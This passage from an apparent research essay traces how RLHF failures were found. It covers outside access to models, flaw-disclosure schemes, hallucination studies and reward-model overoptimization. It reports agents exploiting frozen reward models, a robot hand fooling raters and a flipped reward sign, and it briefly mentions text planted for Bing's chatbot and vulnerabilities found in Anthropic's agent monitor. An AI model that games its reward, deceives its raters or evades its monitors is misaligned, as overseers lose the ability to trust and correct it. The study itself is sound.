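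Average results on a fixed set of prompts are even less informative about how a model will behave with hostile users. A commenter on Christiano's essay made this point about Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose users planted text for it to find in search results. Two models can differ by only a few points on an ordinary benchmark and still behave very differently once thousands of people are trying to break them.

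Knowing about a problem doesn't guarantee acting on it, either. OpenAI admitted in March 2022 that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it could have, because it had first thought of the model as an internal research artifact. Staff already knew that such text was a problem, but it became urgent when they expected to have customers.

The laboratory's findings also depended more directly on a product. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on 26,584 prompts from API customers and 6,623 from contractors. All 31,144 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage came from customers, as did those in the main test set. Public datasets would have been a poor replacement. Classification and question answering, which are common in such datasets because a computer can grade them, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing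 and brainstorming made up about 57%. When OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on two large academic collections of tasks, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the resulting models' answers nearly four times out of five.

Someone who credits the laboratories can reply that contractors could have written similar prompts, including the one about socks and meditation. To some extent they did. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI needed contractors to write the prompts for its first InstructGPT model, and their prompts still make up almost nine in ten of those in the supervised stage.

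But the contractors' prompts were less likely to be sensitive. OpenAI's labels mark 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts, which came mostly from customers, as sensitive, compared with 0.9% of those in the supervised stage. The comparison is rough because not every prompt has every label. OpenAI had asked the contractors for arbitrary, varied tasks, and they would surely have written more sensitive ones if given different instructions. For some prompts, OpenAI gave them summaries of what people on the API's waiting list said they wanted to do with it. Those applicants had not used the product yet, which suggests that a developer can learn a fair amount about demand before release, provided it has announced something that people want to apply for.

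## The view that access for outside researchers was enough

API customers complained that InstructGPT wrote less creatively. Their complaint suggests a middle view, that failures come to light when independent people have access to a model, and that a developer can give them access without releasing a mass product.

The people who come closest to holding this view are campaigning for better outside testing. They write mostly about what companies should do next, so their writing gives only indirect evidence of how people found the faults of RLHF.

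### Proposals for access and disclosure

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described a middle option between publishing a model and keeping it secret. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model, preferably through a cloud service that the developer controls. Shevlane's aim was to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, but others saw it as a way to let outsiders study models they could not train themselves. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends such access for academics, including social scientists and ethicists. But according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the APIs of the time gave access that was too shallow and inflexible for much of this research.

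Researchers also feared losing the access they had. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote that the leading companies' terms of service forbade tests of most sensitive flaws. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts over research in the public interest. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure rules (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbor). They suggested that universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, so that companies could not favor friendly researchers. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its own safe harbor to academic work on model safety.

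Finding a flaw helps little if the finder has nowhere to report it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting the software security custom of telling the vendor first and allowing it time to respond before telling the public. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and concluded that reporting was "not working at present". Even experienced researchers struggled to work out where to send a report. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and there was little evidence that developers told competitors whose models might share a flaw. The team built a form that can send one report to many recipients.

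Three of the four developers' forms in that survey accept only vulnerabilities, a computer security term for weaknesses that may lead to harm. The fourth is for safety incidents. Someone who notices that a chatbot's poems all sound alike would have trouble reporting it through any of these forms.

### Whether outsiders find what staff miss

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every serious flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in settings its makers never considered. The evidence for this is uneven. The 2024 safe-harbor proposal lists many flaws that outsiders found in released models, including weaknesses in languages with little training text and ways to remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the company's own API.

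Such a list shows that small groups can find flaws, but not that company staff had missed them, because the companies don't publish everything they know. The systems were also already on the market, and Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that researchers prefer to test products with millions of users.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case from March 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The public never uses that system, so a product launch did not help find them. But the flaws were in a monitor, not in a model's RLHF training, so the case provides little evidence about whether an outsider would have spotted flattery or needless refusals.

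Outside researchers can include staff at a rival company, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's explanation that no single team can explore every productive idea for a test. Anthropic also expected its long, simulated conversations to catch behavior that is less likely to appear in trials with real users. If that is right, some faults are easier to find with better tests than with more users.

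### What outsiders bring

Outsiders and a company's staff care about different things. An artist who tested the image generator Midjourney reported a "visual plagiarism problem", which a company exposed to copyright claims has little reason to publicize. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account.

Independent researchers can also take as long as they like, since they have no product to ship. Testers whom a company invites before release must meet its deadline. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers usually lack time to design new methods or repeat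 failed tests, and often find only the obvious faults.

Freedom to publish varies with the kind of access. Someone who pays for an API may risk a suspended account but needs nobody's approval to post the results. People with privileged access usually give up some of that freedom. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but redacted nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative but let METR share its main conclusions.

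### What outsiders lack

Most outsiders can only send prompts and read replies, which researchers call black-box access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that tests with this access detect too few risks. One reason is that testers can miss rare answers. If a model gives a particular answer 2% of the time, a tester who collects 100 replies has a 13% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigns to each token, the tester can calculate how likely that exact answer is without sampling.

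An outside tester who sees only the final message also can't tell whether training caused a refusal. The refusal may come from the model, from a separate filter that checks the prompt, or from the surrounding website.

Blaming RLHF takes still more information, namely the model's probabilities before and after the reinforcement learning. Under the ideal solution given earlier, training multiplies the odds of answer a over answer b by

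exp( (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β ).

In the earlier example with β at 1, the showy answer rose from 10% to 23%. Its odds against the plain answer rose from 0.11 to 0.30, a factor of about 2.7, and the logarithm of that factor is 1. An outsider with both sets of probabilities could therefore recover the gap in reward, but only as a multiple of β. A gap of one point with β at 1 has exactly the same effect as a gap of a tenth of a point with β at 0.1. To tell a reward model with a strong preference from a slight preference that a low β has amplified, the outsider needs the reward model or the training settings. (Real training only approximates the ideal, so even the ratio would be an estimate.)

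To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers need to compare the finished chatbot with the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Comparing it with the base model mixes the effects of both stages. Outside researchers often couldn't make even that second comparison, and Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues list access to both the base and the tuned model among the things researchers often need. Without training details, users spent months wrongly blaming RLHF for the behavior of text-davinci-002.

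### The objection that access had to be sold

Supporters of deployment object that outsiders could test these models only because companies sold access to them. Even OpenAI's academic program ran on its commercial API. They argue that people who hold the middle view give researchers credit for something that customers paid for.

One argument for this view is that companies ran access programs for researchers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* lists GPT-3 among the models with structured access for academics and people at government or civil-society institutions. These programs show that a company can give access to people who aren't customers, but they have been a poor substitute for open access. Applicants often never learned that a company had rejected them, and many researchers believed that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get access.

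Openly released weights are a stronger answer. Researchers could run Meta's Llama 2 on their own computers, without an account that a company could suspend, and Meta published versions with and without the chat training. OpenAI had earlier released GPT-2's weights, before it had a product to sell. Neither example quite fits the disputed period, since GPT-2 had no RLHF and Llama 2 came out in 2023, after ChatGPT.

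A company can also recruit or pay testers before release. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such testing requires no public users, but the developer chooses the testers and sets the terms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that paying testers can create a conflict of interest.

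The replies largely answer the objection about money. Sales explain why a company built an API, but not how many people had to use it before someone noticed a fault. The objection is stronger when applied to attention. Researchers like to study what the public uses, so few might have wanted to test a model that was available only through a research program.

### Outside testing by December 2026

Outside researchers' access has deepened quickly. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors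 in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September promise.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been slower to give up control over what evaluators publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both had sought significant control because they feared losing trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). In the same article, Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it signs off on reports by new ones.

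On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise is part of an accord with the Trump administration. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as calling the accord nonbinding. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

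Few of these arrangements would test for the faults that people blame on RLHF. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, and the six companies' new controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to cover everyday risks as well, and to examine products in the settings where people use them. Until that happens, an auditor may have far better access than anyone outside OpenAI had in 2022 and still not check whether a model flatters its users.

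### Where the three views part

The three views disagree about whether a given failure should be attributed to RLHF. If the base model already had the fault, research on base models may deserve the credit for finding it, and ChatGPT's users only encountered an existing problem. If reinforcement learning caused the fault or made it worse, showing this required comparing models from before and after that stage. Developers had those models and most outsiders did not, which favors crediting laboratories with finding the causes, even where users complained first.

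They also disagree about whether developers' own measurements were enough. People who credit the laboratories can point to published measurements, such as the 2020 figures on length. Supporters of deployment reply that results on test prompts may not match what users experience. Supporters of outside access add that a company chooses what to measure and what to publish. A measurement made before launch settles the question only if it covered the same fault that users later encountered.

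Nobody measured some failures, so it matters who noticed them. For example, OpenAI's contractors did not record flattery, but any curious employee, research program participant or member of the public might have noticed it. The earliest dated record of such a failure shows who noticed it first, and the number of people who had access at the time suggests how large a group was needed to notice it.

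Finally, the views differ over whether the number of users matters. If a fault appears independently in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A fault that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 conversations, which a few dozen testers could hold in a week. A fault that occurs in one out of a million needs about 3 million conversations for the same chance. Common faults such as wordiness could therefore appear without a mass launch, though someone still had to recognize them. Finding rare ones may take a very large number of ordinary users, or a few people who already suspect what to look for.

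## Hallucination: which part did RLHF cause?

Hallucination is common enough that a few dozen testers would encounter it within a week. When ChatGPT appeared, researchers had been counting invented content for five years, mostly in systems trained without human ratings. So people disagree more about how much of it RLHF added than about who noticed it. The answer depends on which model is used as the baseline.

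### Fabrication before RLHF

Some of the early reports of hallucination come from automatic summarization. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) describes "fake summaries", which misstate the text they are meant to shorten. The paper cut their number by 80% by extracting the facts from each source sentence and making the network use them alongside the sentence.

Translation systems had the same fault, and millions of people were already using them. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) reported that a simple search was enough to find output "completely untethered from the source material". In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), human judges found unrelated content in only 1% to 2% of translations when the text resembled the training data. On unfamiliar kinds of text, 35% of the neural translations read at least fairly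 fluently but failed to convey the source, compared with 4% for the older statistical systems. The older systems also made mistakes on unfamiliar text, but those translations were less likely to read well.

*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich) traced part of the problem to the training method. During training, a translation model always continues a correct translation, but in use it has to continue its own words, including any mistakes. Training that avoids this mismatch reduced the hallucinations, so the mismatch was one cause among others.

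In an early case, reinforcement learning made some image-captioning models fabricate more. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) counted captions that name an object missing from the picture, such as a fork beside a plate of broccoli. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions on the main test did so. The paper also compared five models before and after reinforcement learning that used CIDEr as the reward. CIDEr is an automatic score for how closely a caption matches human ones. It rose for all five models, while the share of captions with an invented object rose for three (in one case from 8.4% to 13.6%), stayed the same for one and fell for one. Rohrbach and colleagues suggested that CIDEr doesn't penalize invented objects enough. The experiment used no human ratings, but a similar result would be expected from any reward that is poor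 at detecting falsehoods.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four systems added or distorted information in 73% to 79% of their summaries. Most of the problems were additions from outside the article, and more than 90% of those were wrong. The human-written summaries also contained unsupported information 77% of the time, because the journalists who wrote them knew things that the articles left out. Those additions were presumably true, but a model trained on such summaries learns to add details and lacks the journalists' knowledge.

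Larger general-purpose models didn't solve the problem. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) were concerned with errors that a model makes because it has learned its training text well. GPT-3's wrong answer to 1,241 × 123 was a failure to learn, which a bigger model might fix. But when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, the best model was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. These figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use, because the researchers chose 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right.

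By February 2022 there was enough of this research for a survey, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, which covers image captions as well as text.

### The effect of RLHF depends on the baseline

OpenAI published two sets of results that separate the stages of training. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues read 30 summaries from each model on each of two datasets and counted how many made only claims the source supported. In January 2022, OpenAI reported how often InstructGPT, GPT-3 and a supervised model invented content on closed-domain tasks, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. It also reported the three models' scores on TruthfulQA.

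| Training after pretraining | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts, 2019 | Accurate summaries of news, 2019 | Closed-domain answers with invented content, 2022 | TruthfulQA score, 2022 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| RLHF alone | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | not reported | not reported |
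| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 17.2% | 0.413 |

In 2019 RLHF alone seemed to nearly eliminate hallucination in summaries, but largely by teaching the model to copy whole sentences from the article, which usually stay true. When Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF after supervised fine-tuning, the model copied far less, and its lead in accuracy over the supervised model shrank to three summaries on one dataset and one on the other. With 30 texts, gaps that small could be chance. The models that paraphrased often introduced errors by swapping names or merging sentences. There is little sign that RLHF made the sentences the model wrote itself more accurate.

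The 2022 figures support opposite conclusions, depending on which model InstructGPT is compared with. InstructGPT invented content less than half as often as GPT-3, so OpenAI could fairly say that its new models made up facts less often. (The later paper by Ouyang and colleagues gives 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3.) But the supervised model had already brought the rate down to 7.8%, and the rate more than doubled after reinforcement learning. The comparison with GPT-3 is useful for choosing between those two models, but finding out what RLHF caused requires the comparison with the supervised model, which differs from InstructGPT only in the last stages of training.

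Both comparisons are confounded. Customers had written most of the test prompts to use with earlier InstructGPT models, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Also, a base model that continues the prompt instead of carrying out the request will stray from the text it was given.

Answer length may distort the comparison with the supervised model, since raters' preferences tend to make answers longer and a longer answer has more room for error. If every sentence from either model had the same chance of containing something invented, making answers 2.3 times as long would be enough to raise the rate from 7.8% to 17.2%. The rates alone can't show whether this happened. If it did, readers would still meet more falsehoods per answer, but the remedy would be shorter answers rather than better-informed raters.

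Reinforcement learning helped on TruthfulQA, where the score doubled from the supervised model to InstructGPT. Lin and colleagues count "I don't know" as truthful, so a model could raise its truthfulness score by declining to answer, but InstructGPT also gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. But the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

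The two tests measure different faults, so RLHF could well reduce one and increase the other. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats popular myths, which raters can often recognize. The closed-domain test checks whether it adds information that a supplied text doesn't contain. Neither covers questions such as when an obscure person was born, where the model has no text to consult and no popular myth to repeat. Closed-domain tasks were also a small part of what customers wanted, with summarization, extraction and questions about a supplied text together making up less than 9% of the labeled API prompts.

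### How tuning can add fabrication

Raters reward invention when they can't detect it. Suppose a model can either give a specific detail or admit that it doesn't know. The detail is right with probability p, and a rater notices a wrong detail with probability d. If the rater prefers the specific answer unless they notice an error, it wins with probability

1 − (1 − p)d.

When d is below one half, the specific answer wins most of the time even if it is never right. With p at 0.1 and d at 0.4, the specific answer is wrong 90% of the time but still wins 64% of comparisons. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the specific answer 0.58 points higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal tuned model would then give a specific answer 97% of the time if the starting model did so 10% of the time.

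Real raters don't all behave like this. InstructGPT probably hedged because OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility, so a developer can influence how much raters reward hedging. But the contractors still have to recognize which answers call for humility.

Other choices in InstructGPT's training probably favored confident answers. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, contractors put helpfulness first in the comparisons used for training, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI also generally told contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. This was sensible for data quality, but it left the reward model with fewer comparisons on specialist subjects, where it had to generalize from what it had learned on other subjects.

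Written examples can teach fabrication before any reinforcement learning begins. As *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* had explained by December 2021, a model that imitates a better-informed writer learns to state things it can only guess. The BBC summaries are a natural example. Some experimental evidence also supports this. Gekhman and others found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

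OpenAI trained its supervised models for 16 passes through the examples, although they began to overfit after one, because raters and the reward model preferred the results. If the increase in hallucination that Gekhman's team found later in training also occurs in models like these, training for that long would risk more hallucination. The InstructGPT figures don't show whether it did. The supervised model's low rate of closed-domain hallucination is little evidence either way, since the facts were in the prompt, and its TruthfulQA score was only slightly below GPT-3's.

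### Errors from pretraining and grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They start from an easier task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Let E be the set of plausible but false statements and V the set of valid ones. Any language model can serve as a judge if one labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test this judge on an equal mix of true statements from the training distribution and random false ones, and call its error rate err_judge. Then the share of false statements that the model itself generates satisfies

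err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many wrong answers and few right ones. One kind of miscalibration is measured by δ, which compares how much probability the model and the training text each give to the statements above the threshold. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because if the two differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. So a well-trained base model that can't tell true statements from false ones must also generate false ones.

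Birthdays are the clearest example, since no pattern predicts them. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can't distinguish the right date from 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing from the training data by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts correction terms that shrink as the data grows. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18%.

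Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". Its definition of truth is awkward because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 version avoids this by defining errors separately from the training text, but it assumes that the text contains no errors, and the errors in real text should lead models to make more of them.

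Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of language. Developers can also train a base model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think developers have too little incentive to do this, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit.

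"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one, and abstaining scores zero, guessing beats abstaining only when the model is more than 90% sure. The paper recommends this scoring for the main benchmarks, since a developer won't give up points on the tests that everyone reads in order to do well on a separate hallucination test.

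The proof about pretraining is strong evidence that much hallucination is inherited from that stage. The argument about grading is weaker, because it shows what an ideal test-taker would do but not how much real models guess for that reason. In a May 2025 test, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday when asked to answer only if it knew, which fits the argument but doesn't prove it. The problem also isn't specific to RLHF, since a developer who replaced human raters with an automatic check that marked answers right or wrong would reward guessing just as much.

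### What mass use added

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within a few days of its release. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had spent three years devising tests of language models, wrote in Communications of the ACM that the public's tests were often more creative than their own and far more varied. They had never thought to check whether a model could count. They also complained that the public's reports were scattered and unsystematic, and started a public collection of errors. Such a collection is useful for seeing the variety of mistakes but not for estimating their frequency.

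Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with it. In an explanation that Willison (2022) quoted on 6 December, the site said the answers had "a high rate of being incorrect" but looked good and took almost no effort to produce. People had posted thousands of them, many without the expertise or willingness to check them first. Spotting a bad answer often took a careful reading by someone who knew the subject, and the site's volunteers couldn't keep up.

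The moderators didn't publish an error rate, so we can learn little from the ban about how often ChatGPT was wrong. The ban is more useful as evidence about the effects of volume. OpenAI's paid contractors had measured the share of answers with invented content by checking answers one at a time. They had no reason to measure what happens to a community of volunteers when a wrong answer takes seconds to write and much longer to refute.

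In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury case in New York, the plaintiff's lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and in June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Courts in several countries have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings. Lin and colleagues had foreseen in 2021 that false statements by deployed models could deceive people. They also thought that people might avoid using such models for legal or medical advice without clear evidence that they were reliable, but some lawyers used them anyway.

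The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI, has an entry for ChatGPT giving users citations and links that don't exist. The reports under that entry include OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, where the company admitted, ten months before releasing ChatGPT, that the models still "make up facts". The fault was public knowledge before ChatGPT's release, but few people outside the field had any reason to read about it.

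### Two sets of dates

Fabrication that occurs without RLHF and fabrication that tuning adds have separate histories.

| Step | Without RLHF | Added by tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | No clear date; the early papers already describe cases | By December 2021, for written examples |
| Observed | By November 2017, in summaries | January 2022, in OpenAI's figures |
| Measured | By November 2017 in summaries; September 2019 in GPT-2 | January 2022 |
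| Explained | In part from 2018 to 2021; a general proof in November 2023 | By December 2021 for written examples; unsettled for reinforcement learning |
| Acted on | January 2022, when InstructGPT became the API's default | No clear date |

The entry for January 2022 gives OpenAI generous credit. The company published the supervised model's hallucination rate beside InstructGPT's, which is enough to count as a measurement, but in the accompanying text it emphasized only the improvement over GPT-3. Readers had to compare two numbers in a table to see that reinforcement learning might have made hallucination worse. API customers also deserve some of the credit, because they supplied the prompts used in the contractors' evaluations.

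The date for action without RLHF is also debatable, because OpenAI had several reasons to prefer InstructGPT. But truthfulness was one of its stated aims, and the date in the other column lacks even that support. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI blamed hallucination on both the written examples and reinforcement learning, but it didn't say how much each contributed. It could have tested this without a public launch, since it had the supervised model, the RLHF model and contractors who could have counted invented claims per sentence in answers of equal length.

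## Reward-model overoptimization: was a laboratory enough?

OpenAI did not settle how much reinforcement learning adds to hallucination. It studied overoptimization more thoroughly. In this failure, training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. Between 2017 and 2022, OpenAI's researchers, at first working with DeepMind, produced the failure in experiments, measured it and fitted equations to it. They did much of this before OpenAI had put any RLHF model on its API.

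A high score can be misleading because the reward model predicts the raters' choices wrongly, or because the raters themselves are mistaken about the answer. New comparisons can correct a poor reward model, but they don't help when the raters are mistaken, because the raters keep approving the same bad answers.

### Video games and a robot hand

Some researchers expected overoptimization before they had built these systems. Christiano and colleagues cited a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on what happens when an agent maximizes a reward that captures only part of the goal, and they found an example in their own experiments. To test which parts of their method mattered, they trained some reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive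 rallies. A program had generated the comparisons from the true game score, so rater error wasn't the cause. The reward model had learned only part of what wins at Pong because its training clips all came from early play.

The raters were at fault in a case from the same project. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp objects. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object, and the raters watching the video mistook this for a grasp. The researchers solved that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

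Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when nobody corrects a reward model. They took reward models from successful runs on nine games, froze them and trained new agents against them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The published training curves, each from a single run, show the predicted reward rising while the actual game score falls sharply.

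Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. When they kept collecting comparisons during training, raters marked down an exploit soon after the agent began to use it often. But raters also tried to encourage exploration by favoring clips in which the agent seemed to head in a promising direction, and this trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behavior.

### Copied summaries and a flipped sign

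Ziegler and colleagues used the same remedy for text in 2019, collecting comparisons throughout training. This kept the reward model up to date with the raters, but this time the problem was the raters, who rewarded the copying described earlier. They even preferred a program that copied the first three sentences of the text, choosing it over the trained model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news, and over the human-written summaries in 97% and 89% respectively.

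The reward model had therefore learned the raters' preferences fairly well. The base model sometimes copied sentences, the copied sentences were accurate, and training reinforced the copying. The researchers disapproved of the result, but their judgments often differed from the raters'. A researcher and a rater picked the same best summary out of four less than half the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time. The researchers wrote that they "failed to detect and penalize this behavior." Collecting judgments continuously made it harder to catch, because the raters' employer had to return judgments quickly and often discovered poor work only after the reward model had learned from it.

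In the same project, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever raters liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

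This was a coding error rather than overoptimization, since no reward model had misjudged anything, but it is still relevant to how failures are discovered. The people rating the model's output during the run were best placed to notice the fault, but they had no way to act on it. The researchers later suggested giving any rater the power to stop training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt an assembly line.

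### The first curve for text

In its next summarization project, OpenAI switched to large batches of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues retrained the reward model only between batches, so it stayed fixed while the language model trained against it. The Atari agents had found loopholes under the same condition.

They tested how much optimization the reward model could withstand. They trained a series of summarizers against an earlier version of it, each with a different KL penalty weight β, and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. With light optimization, people liked the summaries more. With heavier optimization, their preference fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped. Eventually the scores became anti-correlated with preference, so that a higher score meant a summary people liked less. (Without any KL penalty, one of the 2019 models had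 already descended into repeating words such as "easily".)

Rewards that don't come from human feedback can be overoptimized too. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than it did with a reward model trained on human choices.

When people made small edits that improved a summary, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for human judges. When an edit reversed the roles of the people in a story, the model chose the original 97.2% of the time. Its weakness was that it often rejected improvements that made a summary shorter.

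A small bias can have a large effect after optimization. Suppose a reward model gives a longer answer 0.1 points more than it deserves. On Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues had used a β of 0.03. At that weight, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by e^(0.1/0.03), or about 28. The summarizers could gain little from this bias because their task limited them to fewer than 48 tokens, a limit ChatGPT did not have. Even within that limit, they wrote longer summaries than people had, and correcting for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred the models' summaries by about five percentage points.

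### The 2022 scaling study

The 2020 curve had only a few points, and each required many human judgments. Gao and colleagues wanted to chart the same effect across dozens of reward models of different sizes, which would have been very expensive with human judges. They instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and defined its score as the true quality of an answer.

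The researchers used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout. They set the starting model's average score to zero.

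Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a represents how fast quality improves at first, and b represents how strongly overoptimization then reduces it.

In an invented best-of-n case with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, where R = 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. It returns to zero at d = a/b = 5, and beyond that the optimized model is worse than the one the developer started with. Reaching the peak takes the best of about 1,400 answers, while returning to zero takes the best of roughly 200 billion. In this case, best-of-n could waste effort and lower quality somewhat, but generating enough answers to undo the whole gain would be impractical.

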